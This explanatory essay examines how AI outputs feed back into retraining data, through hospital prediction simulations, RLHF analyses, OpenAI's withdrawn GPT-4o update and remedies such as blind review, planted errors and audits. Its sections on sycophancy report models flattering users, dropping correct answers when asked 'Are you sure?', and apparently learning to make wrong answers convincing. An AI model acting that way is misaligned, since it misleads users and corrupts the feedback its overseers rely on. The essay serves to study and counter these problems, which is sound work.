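In the simulation, whenever a model wrongly predicted a death, the researchers changed the patient's recorded outcome to death with a probability that represented the doctors' trust. They updated the model on the altered records and tested it on patients whose records they had not changed. One model at first gave false alarms for 20% of the patients who survived. When doctors always trusted it, that share rose with each update.

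However, the AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of performance, hardly changed. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk estimate to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the updates had raised the risk estimates without changing the ranking much. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the growth in false alarms.

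The hospital also could not avoid the problem by never updating its model. Using another type of model, the researchers trained one version on records up to 1997 and never updated it. It did worse than a version they retrained every year on correct outcomes, but better than one retrained on altered outcomes. To decide whether to update its model, a hospital would have to know how much the predictions had already affected its records.

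The growth in false alarms slowed considerably when the simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time. Adam and colleagues also let the doctors' trust fall as the model's false alarms on the original records increased. They used the original records because later ones already contained the model's mistakes. Reducing trust in this way helped with one type of model but failed with another. After each update, the researchers reset the model's risk threshold for predicting death so that it appeared to give false alarms for 20% of survivors in all the records combined. For the second type, this threshold rose quickly, which reduced false alarms on the original records. The doctors therefore trusted the model more, and the loop continued.

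The researchers suggest that a hospital could watch the share of recorded deaths that a model had predicted. If that share jumps once doctors start to see the model's predictions, the predictions have probably influenced the records, because putting a model into use does not by itself make it more accurate. The annotators in New York produced a similar jump when their labels moved towards GPT-4's suggestions.

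### Errors that look like a pattern

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined why such errors are hard to remove. They mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded outcome. Besides the hospital records, they used data on income and credit risk.

Three methods for finding mislabelled cases were tested on income and credit data. All three beat chance when the income data was mislabelled at random. Errors that came from the model were harder to find, and on the credit data none of the methods found them better than chance. A random error stands out because it contradicts the labels of similar cases, but a model makes the same mistake on many similar cases, so its errors match one another.

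More flexible models also learned the errors more thoroughly. With correct labels and enough data, a neural network with four hidden layers predicted deaths better than the much simpler logistic regression. But when both models started out wrongly predicting death for 20% of survivors, the network got worse much faster than logistic regression did. All these models were tiny compared with a modern chatbot, so the result is only a reason to test whether larger models behave the same way.

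Human corrections helped more in the simulation than their number would suggest. In one version, a model gave false alarms for 20% of survivors, and doctors corrected half of them at random. In another, a stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 10%, and nobody corrected any. About the same number of errors entered the records at first, but the model with corrections deteriorated less. The stricter threshold removed only borderline false alarms, while the doctors also corrected some of the model's most confident ones.

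Real users are unlikely to correct errors at random. The tax assistant's users correct its mistakes in addition but accept its confident statements about the law, so their corrections would probably protect the next model less than the simulated doctors' corrections did.

The crudest remedy the researchers tried was also the most effective. They excluded every patient whose death the model had predicted from the new training data, which removed all the outcomes that its false alarms could have changed. A developer could likewise exclude approvals from people who had just read the answer, but for most chatbots that would discard nearly all approvals.

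### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

An AI system's correct warnings can make its own records misleading. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital since October 2020 about patients likely to deteriorate. If a warning is correct and doctors act on it in time, the patient recovers and the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. A model trained on these records would learn that such patients are safe.

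The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and medical records. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of them, and whether they agreed with an alert was associated with what they did next. The researchers then used simulations to estimate the effects of retraining. In the scenario closest to CHARTwatch's real performance, they assumed that the system flagged 70% of the patients who would otherwise deteriorate and that the alerts saved 10% of those flagged. Out of every 100 patients who would otherwise deteriorate, seven would therefore be saved and recorded as false alarms.

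Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time. This effect is much milder than the runaway false alarms in the earlier simulations. It is also the only estimate here based on how clinicians responded to a working system, although the retraining was simulated.

The same thing could happen to the tax assistant if its developer trained it on penalties instead of thumbs-ups. Suppose the assistant correctly warns salaried employees not to claim the deduction. They follow the advice, so none are penalized. A new model trained on these outcomes might drop the warning because the claim no longer seems to lead to penalties. People would then claim the deduction, the penalties would return, and the model after that would restore the warning.

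*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that such cycles can go on indefinitely. In the paper's model, people respond to each risk score by trying to prevent the harm, and the developer fits the next score to the resulting outcomes. The scores eventually alternate between two values if people respond strongly enough, or settle at a level that already includes the effect of the response if it is weaker. In both cases, a doctor can't tell from the score how much danger a patient would be in without help.

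Reports of events are safer training data if they come with a record of what the assistant advised and whether the user followed the advice. For example, the absence of a penalty is evidence that a tax deduction was allowed only if the user claimed it, and a user who was warned against it may not have.

### What keeps a loop bounded

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) asked how much fresh human input is needed to keep a model from drifting when some of its outputs return as training data. In their main example, people post photographs online, and some write their own tags while others accept an AI's tags. The developer later retrains the AI on all the tagged photographs.

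They measured bias as the gap between how often something appears in the model's labels and how often it appears in people's labels, such as the share of medical workers tagged as nurses. Suppose each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model. If a model never exaggerates the bias in its training data by more than δ, then its bias can never exceed

((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × δ,

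however many rounds follow.

The bound has the same form as the retraining loop. Let *s* be the model's share of the new labels, *k*/(*m* + *k*). In the long run, the training data contain *s* times the model's bias, and the model adds at most δ, so

model's bias = *s* × model's bias + δ,

which gives a bias of δ/(1 − *s*). With *s* in place of α and δ in place of η, this is the formula for the tax assistant. If the model supplies half of the new labels, bias can reach 2δ, and if it supplies 80%, bias can reach 5δ.

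The bound is useful only if δ is small. In one experiment, half the pictures showed dogs, and the model's initial bias was slight. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy improved because it had ten times as much data.

In another experiment, a model labelled photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. It labelled 90% of the people as women at the start and 97% after 16 rounds. With a δ of 20 points and a multiplier of five, the bound on the bias was 100 points, so it did not rule out any level of bias.

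A model can exaggerate a bias because it is trained to be accurate. Suppose two thirds of the medical workers in a set of photographs are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. Labeling everyone a nurse gives the highest score. Labeling a random two thirds as nurses produces more mistakes but keeps the proportions right, so the next model inherits no extra bias. Similarly, if 60% of the feedback on the deduction supports the wrong rule, a chatbot that always gives the most popular answer is always wrong, while one that reproduces the mixture is wrong 60% of the time. Users who ask the second chatbot twice may also notice that its answers contradict each other.

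Taori and Hashimoto assume that the *m* human labels come from people whom the model has not influenced. Labels from dependent users should be counted with the model's own. Suppose people supply half of the new labels, but 60% of those people accept the model's answer without checking it. Only 20% of the new labels are then independent, and the multiplier is five instead of two. A developer who counted every human label as independent would underestimate the limit by more than half.

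### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how user ratings can affect both a model's training and the decision to release it. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The company believes the update's changes, including a new signal based on user ratings, together weakened the main signal that had limited *sycophancy*, or excessive eagerness to please.

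The A/B tests before the launch, in which a small number of users tried the new version, also went well. But if users tend to reward agreement, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will do well in a test that counts thumbs-ups. The test users had different conversations from those in the training data, but they could have had the same bias.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their job was to judge it partly against OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, so they had a standard other than whether an answer pleased them. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had liked it, and later called the launch a mistake. Like the user ratings, the company's other behavioural tests had looked good, and none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

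The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback, which had helped justify the launch, also helped reveal the mistake.

The episode suggests that many users share a preference for agreeable answers, and that a developer who trains and tests on their ratings can end up with a model that agrees too much. It doesn't show that those users had learned errors from GPT-4o, since someone who had never used a chatbot might enjoy flattery just as much. It also can't show how much harm the ratings alone did, because the update included other changes, such as changes to the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that several of the changes may have contributed.

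OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users eventually find tiresome. It would help less with the deduction, because a filer who never hears from the tax authority may stay satisfied for years. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over qualitative concerns even if A/B tests looked good. These promises date from spring 2025 and don't establish how much weight OpenAI or its competitors give to user ratings in 2026.

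### Why people reward agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, supporting the idea that users like agreeable answers. It also found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

An earlier version of the paper from 2025 describes two of them in detail. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to take the person's side or not to. People whose chatbot took their side rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

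People who used the agreeable chatbot also rated themselves about 25% more in the right about the conflict than the other group did, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A developer would therefore receive higher ratings from people whose judgement the chatbot had distorted. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations where Claude's users showed signs of false beliefs.

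Personal conflicts often have no correct answer to check the rating against. In the other experiment, Cheng and colleagues therefore used disputes in which most people on an online forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. The forum's majority judgment is a reasonable standard for manners, but a weaker one than a tax code. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, so they don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

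### How training can magnify a small preference

Training can turn a small preference, such as a 9% difference in ratings, into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

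They use a standard idealised description of training, in which the probability of each answer changes in proportion to exp(β × reward). The number β represents how strongly training pushes the chatbot towards high scores. When a user states a false belief, this gives

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × (*A* / *C*),

where *A* is the average of exp(β × reward) over answers that agree with the user, and *C* is the same average over answers that correct the user. Sycophancy increases if *A* is larger than *C*.

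Suppose a chatbot agrees with users' false beliefs 30% of the time, and agreeing answers always score one point more than corrections (the figures here and below are illustrative). Training with β at 1 raises the rate of agreement to 54%, and stronger training on the same preferences, with β at 2, raises it to 76%. If the chatbot had started by agreeing only 0.1% of the time, training with β at 1 would raise the rate to 0.27%. The danger is therefore greatest where the chatbot does not already give one kind of answer almost every time.

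The average score of the agreeing answers can be a poor guide to how training will change the amount of agreement. Suppose corrections always score 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Corrections have the higher average, and light training (β at 0.5) reduces agreement from 30% to 26%. But stronger training (β at 2) raises it to 71%, because the few charming answers become much more likely. A developer who tested the chatbot after light training might conclude that the ratings were making it more honest.

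Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward model's scores to bias among the people who compare answers. In their computational experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed the models' behaviour in every setup they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy, though this would not remove any sycophancy the model already had.

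A sycophantic model can also make a user's challenge less useful as a check. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of models' answers, although the question gives no information about what might be wrong. Training on human approval is a likely cause, according to the paper, but the study did not examine the models' internal workings. If the tax assistant abandons a correct answer when the pupil questions it, she may take that as proof that she was right.

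### Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

People can spot flattery if they look for it. Training on approval could have a subtler effect if models learned to make wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts were correct.

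Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF made the models better at persuading people that their answers were right but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions about texts and by 18.3% for the programming problems. In the retraining loop, this corresponds to a higher adoption rate, so later reports would have missed more errors.

An experiment in the paper's appendix rewarded models for being correct instead. Their accuracy improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions about texts, the models learned to choose the right answer but not to explain it well, so people often said they were unsure. A developer who judged this training by approval would have seen little reason to continue it.

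In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the main result. They examined the code and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and easy for the models to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In a post with the same title, they add that they don't dispute the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

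A developer therefore shouldn't use the original figures to estimate how much an ordinary training run raises the adoption rate. But the corrected experiment doesn't rule out the effect elsewhere. To measure it, a developer would have to give people answers known to be wrong from both the old and the new model and compare how many they accept from each.

### From agreement to learned errors

Sycophancy and learning from an AI can also reinforce each other. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a person who tells a chatbot a theory and receives examples chosen to fit it. If the person assumes the examples are a fair sample of the world, each one seems to be new evidence. Even if they reason correctly from what they saw, they become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

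They tested this with 557 people and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. They stated a guess, saw another sequence and tried again. Many people suspect a narrower rule, such as that each number is two more than the last. The sequence 8-10-12 would fit that guess as well as the real rule, so it would seem to confirm the guess without testing it. The sequence 2-8-14 would show the guess was wrong.

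When the chatbot presented random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when it had no special instructions about which sequences to choose. The chatbot without special instructions raised participants' confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses. More people dropped out of the random-sequence group before giving a final confidence rating, so comparisons of confidence with that group are less certain.

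Participants in this game started with their own wrong guesses, but the pupil got hers from the tax assistant. She might tell a newer version that salaried employees can claim the deduction and ask whether she has understood the rule. If training on approval has made the assistant more agreeable, it may confirm the rule and give a supporting example. She would then feel more confident in an error that an earlier version taught her, and her thumbs-up would go into the training data for the next version.

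## What would restore an independent check?

To break this cycle, a developer needs some judgements that the assistant did not shape. The table lists six ways to get them or to measure how badly they are needed. The last column covers errors that the assistant and its users both picked up from another source, such as a popular tax guide.

| Remedy | Deference | Learning from the system | Shared outside source |
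|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judgement before the answer appears | Cuts it | No effect | No effect |
| Planted errors | Measures it | Mostly misses it | Mostly misses it |
| Withholding some answers at random | Cuts it on those cases | No effect | No effect |
| Comparing users of different systems | Exposes it if the systems err differently | Exposes it if the systems err differently | No effect |
| Rating after the outcome | Cuts it if the outcome is clear | Cuts it if the outcome is clear | Cuts it if the outcome is clear |
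| Auditing against untouched records | Cuts it | Cuts it | Cuts it unless the records contain the error |

### Blind judgement first

The simplest remedy is for the developer to collect and store reviewers' own answers before showing them the assistant's, so that the assistant's answer can't change the stored ones. People adjust their judgement once they see an answer. In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants shifted their judgements towards an AI's prediction when they saw it, and shifted further under time pressure.

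*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this design to test an AI that rates teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. Their agreement with one another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.38 in the first, blind round to 0.50 in the second. A developer with only the second round would have seen 0.50 and could not have told how much of that agreement came from the AI.

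Blind review is slow because reviewers have to work out each answer from scratch. Many users, like the trusting filer, don't know enough to do it.

Blind review also doesn't undo what reviewers have already learned from the assistant. The pupil would still apply the assistant's rule when answering blind, and Glickman and Sharot's participants drifted towards an AI's bias even in their blind answers. A developer therefore has to choose blind reviewers by where they learned the subject. The accountant qualifies if she didn't learn from the tax guide that the assistant's error came from.

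Reviewers who are independent of the AI can still share a gap in their knowledge. One of the videos placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they rated it blind. One commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. Their agreement was very little evidence that the explanation was correct, because nobody in the group knew enough to object.

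### Planted errors

A developer can measure how often reviewers object to wrong answers by showing them some it knows are wrong. Dong and colleagues replaced some of the AI's second-round scores with scores at least two points away from the original. After discarding doubtful cases, they had 26 planted errors, nine too favourable to the video and 17 too harsh. The experts were told to verify the AI's scores but didn't know that any were fake.

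The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 51% of the inflated scores and 40% of the deflated ones. They caught larger errors more often, with rates of 29% for errors of two points, 41% for three and 55% for four. In random pairs of one planted error and one correct score, they gave the planted error the lower agreement rating 77% of the time (an AUC of 0.77).

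An objection from these experts had a likelihood ratio of about 4.4, and the absence of an objection had a ratio of about 1.6. They were far from blind followers, but they missed more than half of the planted errors.

The two objection rates also let a developer correct an apparent error rate. If reviewers object to a share *h* of planted errors and a share *f* of right answers, then

true error rate = (share of all answers objected to − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

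Suppose reviewers with the experts' rates object to 16.8% of the tax assistant's answers (an illustrative figure). The formula gives a true error rate of 20%, but this is right only if reviewers catch the assistant's own errors as often as the planted ones. If they catch only 25% of its own errors, the true error rate is about 45%.

The catch rate for real errors is probably lower. Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that someone could verify from the video, and dropped those that required outside knowledge or on which the experts had no clear consensus. The experts had also rated every video blind beforehand, so they could compare the AI's score with their own. Ordinary users have neither advantage. A developer can also plant only errors it recognises. If nobody at the company knows that the rule about the deduction is wrong, the company won't use it as a test.

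Planting errors in a live product could harm users, who may, for example, file a tax return based on one. The method is therefore better suited to paid reviewers than to customers. If it is used with customers, the developer should at least correct each planted error immediately.

The developer should also ask reviewers directly whether they agree with the AI. In Dong and colleagues' study, experts revised 21% of their ratings next to planted errors and 17% next to correct scores, so revisions alone would hardly have distinguished errors from correct scores. Most experts who spotted a planted error kept their original rating, which was sensible but did not record the error they had found.

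### Withholding some answers at random

Sometimes acting on an AI's output prevents the developer from learning whether it was right. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, studied models that predict blood test results from hospital records. If a model predicts a result with near certainty, an alert advises the doctor not to order the test. When doctors follow this advice, the remaining tests are the ones whose results are hard to predict, so the model looks worse than it is. In simulations with records from Stanford's hospitals, the measured AUC was up to 20% too low, which could lead a hospital to scrap a useful system.

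One proposed remedy is to withhold a small, random share of the alerts. Doctors then order tests in those cases as usual. Because the share is known, each result can be weighted to represent the missing ones. If 5% of alerts are withheld, each result from a withheld alert counts 20 times.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions (again illustrative). It is confident about 600 and right on 95% of them, and unsure about 400 and right on 70%. Its true accuracy is 85%. If doctors cancel all 600 tests, the hospital sees only the hard cases and calculates 70%. If it withholds 30 of the 600 alerts, it can expect about 28.5 correct predictions among them. Counted 20 times each, these stand for 570, and

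(570 + 280) / 1,000 = 85%.

In Corbin and colleagues' simulations, the weighted estimates recovered the true AUC at every setting but became less precise as the withheld share shrank. In the example, one extra mistake among the 30 cases would lower the estimated accuracy by two percentage points.

Corbin and colleagues discard tests that a doctor ordered in spite of an alert, so their method needs no assumption about which doctors obey the alerts. That is its main advantage over correcting the records afterwards, because the records may not show why doctors override an alert. But the results come from a simulation, and they concern a model whose predictions a blood test can confirm or refute.

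The developer of the tax assistant could withhold its answer from one user in 20 and refer them to the tax authority's guidance instead. Suppose 90% of salaried filers claim the deduction when they see the assistant's answer, compared with 30% when they don't. The 60-point difference is the assistant's influence on that decision. Among people who had used the assistant for two years, the figures might be 90% and 85%. The developer could mistake this small difference for a sign that experienced users think for themselves, when most are applying a rule the assistant taught them.

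Withholding help also has a downside, and how serious it is depends on the help. In the blood test example, the downside was a test that the patient probably didn't need. A hospital would find it much harder to justify randomly withholding warnings about patients whose condition is getting worse. People may also refuse to take part, as many of METR's developers did, or ask another chatbot.

### Other AI systems and their users

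People who use different assistants learn from different sources. If only one of two tax assistants has the wrong rule about the deduction, its users will approve the rule and the other's users will object to it, even if all of them defer completely to their own assistant. The disagreement gives the developer enough reason to look up the law, even without knowing in advance who is right. A related proposal is to give each reviewer a second AI to check the first. Both ideas depend on different systems making different mistakes.

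Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven developers. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of reports,

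9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2,

so the nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

The nine models' majority answer was right on 72.0% of the pairs, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the majority of nine models with the same accuracy but independent errors would have been right on about 94%, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a developer would need an answer key to find out which model is best. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

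Using models from different companies didn't prevent correlated errors. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two developers, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users who learn from these models could end up with many of the same false beliefs without ever having used the same product.

Human annotators had often disagreed about the sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Yet even on the 179 pairs that people found clearest, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent models. Kohli estimated that groups of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges across the three sets, roughly twice the number for the models, although this estimate assumes that the annotators are interchangeable. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be either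 more alike or less alike.

Suppose the tax assistant and a second AI each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39. The second AI would still catch some of the tax assistant's errors.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's errors that the second AI repeats | 20% | 51% |
| Questions on which the two disagree | 32% | 20% |
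| Chance that the assistant is wrong if they disagree | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the assistant is wrong if they agree | 6% | 13% |

A disagreement is equally informative in both columns, since exactly one of the two must be wrong. Correlation makes disagreements rarer and agreement less reassuring. The second AI is useful for choosing which answers a person should examine, but its agreement shouldn't be enough to accept an answer. Showing its answer to reviewers could even do harm. If two assistants both told the trusting filer he could claim the deduction, he would have more reason than before to stop checking.

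### Ratings after the outcome

A developer can collect more reports like the penalised filer's complaint by asking users about the result months later, rather than waiting for angry users to write in. Asking about events, such as whether the tax authority accepted the deduction, reduces the influence of both deference and learning on users' answers, because even the pupil can answer such questions correctly.

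The users who reply may not be typical. Suppose 1,000 users claimed a deduction and 100 received a penalty. If everyone with a penalty replies but only half of the others do, the developer receives 550 replies, 100 of which report a penalty. That is a rate of 18%, when the true rate is 10%. Corbin and colleagues simulated this kind of selection too. When cases with one outcome were twice as likely to enter the records as cases with the other, a model whose positive predictions were right 75% of the time appeared to be right 61% or 86% of the time, depending on which outcome was overrepresented.

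If the developer knows the response rates, it can correct the figure by counting each reply from an unpenalised user twice, which gives 100 in 1,000 again. It usually doesn't know them, but it can get a more accurate figure by following up with a small random sample of users until nearly all have replied.

Outcomes also arrive late. A company that updates its assistant every month would be learning about the mistakes of a version it had long since replaced, though it would still find errors that survive every update. Some errors, such as wrongly advising against a deduction, never lead to a penalty, so someone has to find them by comparing the answer with the law.

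### Audits against records the system did not influence

An audit provides an independent check directly. A tax lawyer checks a sample of the assistant's answers against the tax code, court decisions and rulings by the tax authority. The audit doesn't rely on users' beliefs, so neither deference nor learning can distort the result. If the sample included an error about the deduction, the lawyer would see it.

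Such audits are expensive, and suitable records may be hard to find. Old rulings go out of date when the law changes. Recent tax returns may already contain the assistant's mistakes, much as the hospital records in Adam and colleagues' simulations came to contain the model's mistakes. A developer that wants clean records in five years has to set some aside now, or note which ones the assistant could have affected.

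An audit can also lose its independence if the auditor sees the AI's output. In the EduPanel study, a researcher set the reference scores after reading the experts' blind ratings, their discussion and the AI's own commentary. The AI's scores differed from this reference by 0.55 points on average, and from a consensus of the blind ratings alone by 0.85. The AI's comments may have helped the researcher correct real mistakes, like the one about cell division, or they may have pulled the reference towards the AI. Dong and colleagues can't separate these two explanations, so they base their main comparison between the AI and the experts on the blind consensus.

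### Correcting many reports with a small blind sample

No company can have a tax lawyer check every answer. But it can use a few hundred careful judgements to correct many thousands of dependent reports. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a small set of trusted labels with a large set of cheap predictions. Their predictions come from a machine-learning model, but the same arithmetic works if users' reports take their place:

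corrected error rate = error rate in all reports + (error rate in blind sample − error rate in reports on the same sample).

The part in brackets measures how far the reports are off. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this kind of correction a *rectifier*.

Take the earlier assistant, which is wrong 20% of the time and whose users accept 60% of its errors. The developer has 10,000 reports and calculates an error rate of 8%. It then draws another 500 answers at random, for which it also has user reports, and pays accountants to judge the questions blind. Suppose they find that 100 of the 500 answers are wrong. Users objected to only 40 of these, or 8% of the sample. The corrected rate is

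8% + (20% − 8%) = 20%.

The uncertainty has two parts, one from each set of data. The 95% confidence interval is the corrected rate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 500 + variance of the reports / 10,000),

where a difference is 1 if users missed an error that the accountants found and 0 otherwise. The variances are 0.12 × 0.88 and 0.08 × 0.92, which gives a margin of 2.9 percentage points.

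| Data used | Estimated error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 user reports | 8% | 7.5% to 8.5% |
| 500 blind judgements | 20% | 16.5% to 23.5% |
| Both | 20% | 17.1% to 22.9% |

The reports alone give the narrowest interval, but it is far from the true value. The combined estimate's accuracy comes almost entirely from the blind judgements. Adding the reports makes it somewhat more precise, since the developer would need about 730 blind judgements to get an equally narrow interval without them.

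The more closely user reports track the truth, the fewer trusted labels are needed. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a rule of thumb for when predictions far outnumber trusted labels: the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about *R*², the squared correlation between predictions and truth. The reductions below assume an assistant that is wrong 20% of the time and users who never object to a right answer.

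| Adoption rate | Apparent error rate | Blind judgements saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 8% |
| 1 | 0% | none |

If reviewers objected at the same rates as the EduPanel experts, 44% and 10%, they would save about 13%. The most dependent users' reports need the most correction, but these users can help least with correcting them.

Very noisy reports can make the basic method worse than using the blind sample alone. If users decided whether to object to an answer by tossing a coin, the margin of error in the example would grow from 3.5 points to 5.7. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the reports according to how informative they turn out to be, so useless reports get a weight close to zero.

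An AI judge could replace the users in this calculation. However, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that if the judge is no more capable than the system it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

Methods of this type make no assumptions about the errors in user feedback, but Egami and Shin point out that they require high-quality labels and control over which cases are labeled. If the developer lets accountants pick the answers that interest them, the correction applies only to answers of that kind. If it hires people like the pupil, who miss half of the errors even when they judge blind, the corrected rate is 10%, and the confidence interval doesn't account for the errors they miss. The method adjusts the users' rate to match the blind judges' rate, even when the blind judges are wrong.

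The correction also applies only to the average error rate. If one question in 1,000 concerns the deduction, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no such question, so the developer can estimate the overall error rate quite accurately and still miss this error. To find it, the developer could sample more heavily from topics on which users never object, then weight the results to account for the oversampling. The correction also has to be repeated for each new version, because users may accept a different share of that version's errors.

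### Are independent reviewers good enough?

A reviewer who never sees the assistant's answers may be less accurate than one who copies them. Someone might therefore object that withholding the answers takes away useful help, and that it seems odd to correct a good source with a worse one.

The evidence gives this objection some support. After Dong and colleagues' experts saw the AI's genuine scores, their average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The reference was partly based on the AI's comments, but the distance still fell by 0.05 to 0.10 points against references built only from the blind ratings. The study had no group that rated the videos twice without seeing the AI, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that more experienced participants relied less on the AI, which protects them from its errors but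 may lead them to ignore good advice.

However, accuracy is the wrong measure of a check. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. The table uses illustrative figures to compare three reviewers. The dependent reviewer accepts 80 of the wrong answers and all 900 right ones. The other two answer each question without seeing the assistant's answer, make errors unrelated to the assistant's, and object whenever their answer differs from the assistant's.

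| Reviewer | Reviewer's accuracy | Objections to wrong answers | Objections to right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 92% | 20 | 0 |
| Blind and competent | 80% | 80 | 180 |
| Blind and weak | 55% | 55 | 405 |

The dependent reviewer gives the best answers but finds the fewest errors. That reviewer is the best choice for a taxpayer who wants one person's opinion. A developer who wants to find the assistant's mistakes learns more from the competent blind reviewer, as long as someone can look up all 260 disputed answers. The weak reviewer is nearly useless for either purpose. Only 12% of the answers that reviewer disputes are wrong, compared with 10% of answers picked at random.

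So the objection holds for independent reviewers who know very little, but not for those who are merely less accurate than the assistant. It also points to a risk in the correction method, which treats blind judgements as the truth. The competent blind reviewer disagrees with 26% of the assistant's answers, so a developer who counted every disagreement as an error would put the error rate at 26% instead of 10%. Blind judgements are good enough for deciding where to look for errors, but they need support from records, outcomes or several specialists with different training to serve as the standard of correctness.

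A developer can collect both kinds of judgement. Reviewers first answer without seeing the assistant's answer, then see it and give a final answer. The developer uses the first answer in the evaluation and gives the final one to whoever needs the best available advice. This requires reviewers to look at every case twice.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems address both deference and feedback loops. Under Article 14, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware that they may tend to rely on its output automatically or too much. The Act's term for this tendency is "automation bias".

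Awareness is a weak safeguard, since Vicente and Matute's warnings reduced but didn't eliminate the errors people copied from an AI. Article 14 comes closest to an independent check in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. With some exceptions, for example in law enforcement and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Although they confirm it separately, both can see the match that the system proposed, so both can defer to it.

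The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to remove, or at least limit as much as they can, the risk that biased outputs will shape the systems' later inputs. Developers must also take appropriate measures against any feedback loops that remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats such loops as one way the data a model receives can come to differ from its training data.

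The wording seems broad enough to include a loop that runs through users' beliefs, in which the assistant teaches the pupil a rule and then learns the same rule from her ratings. But a provider that uses ratings to train a separate successor might argue that neither system continued to learn after release.

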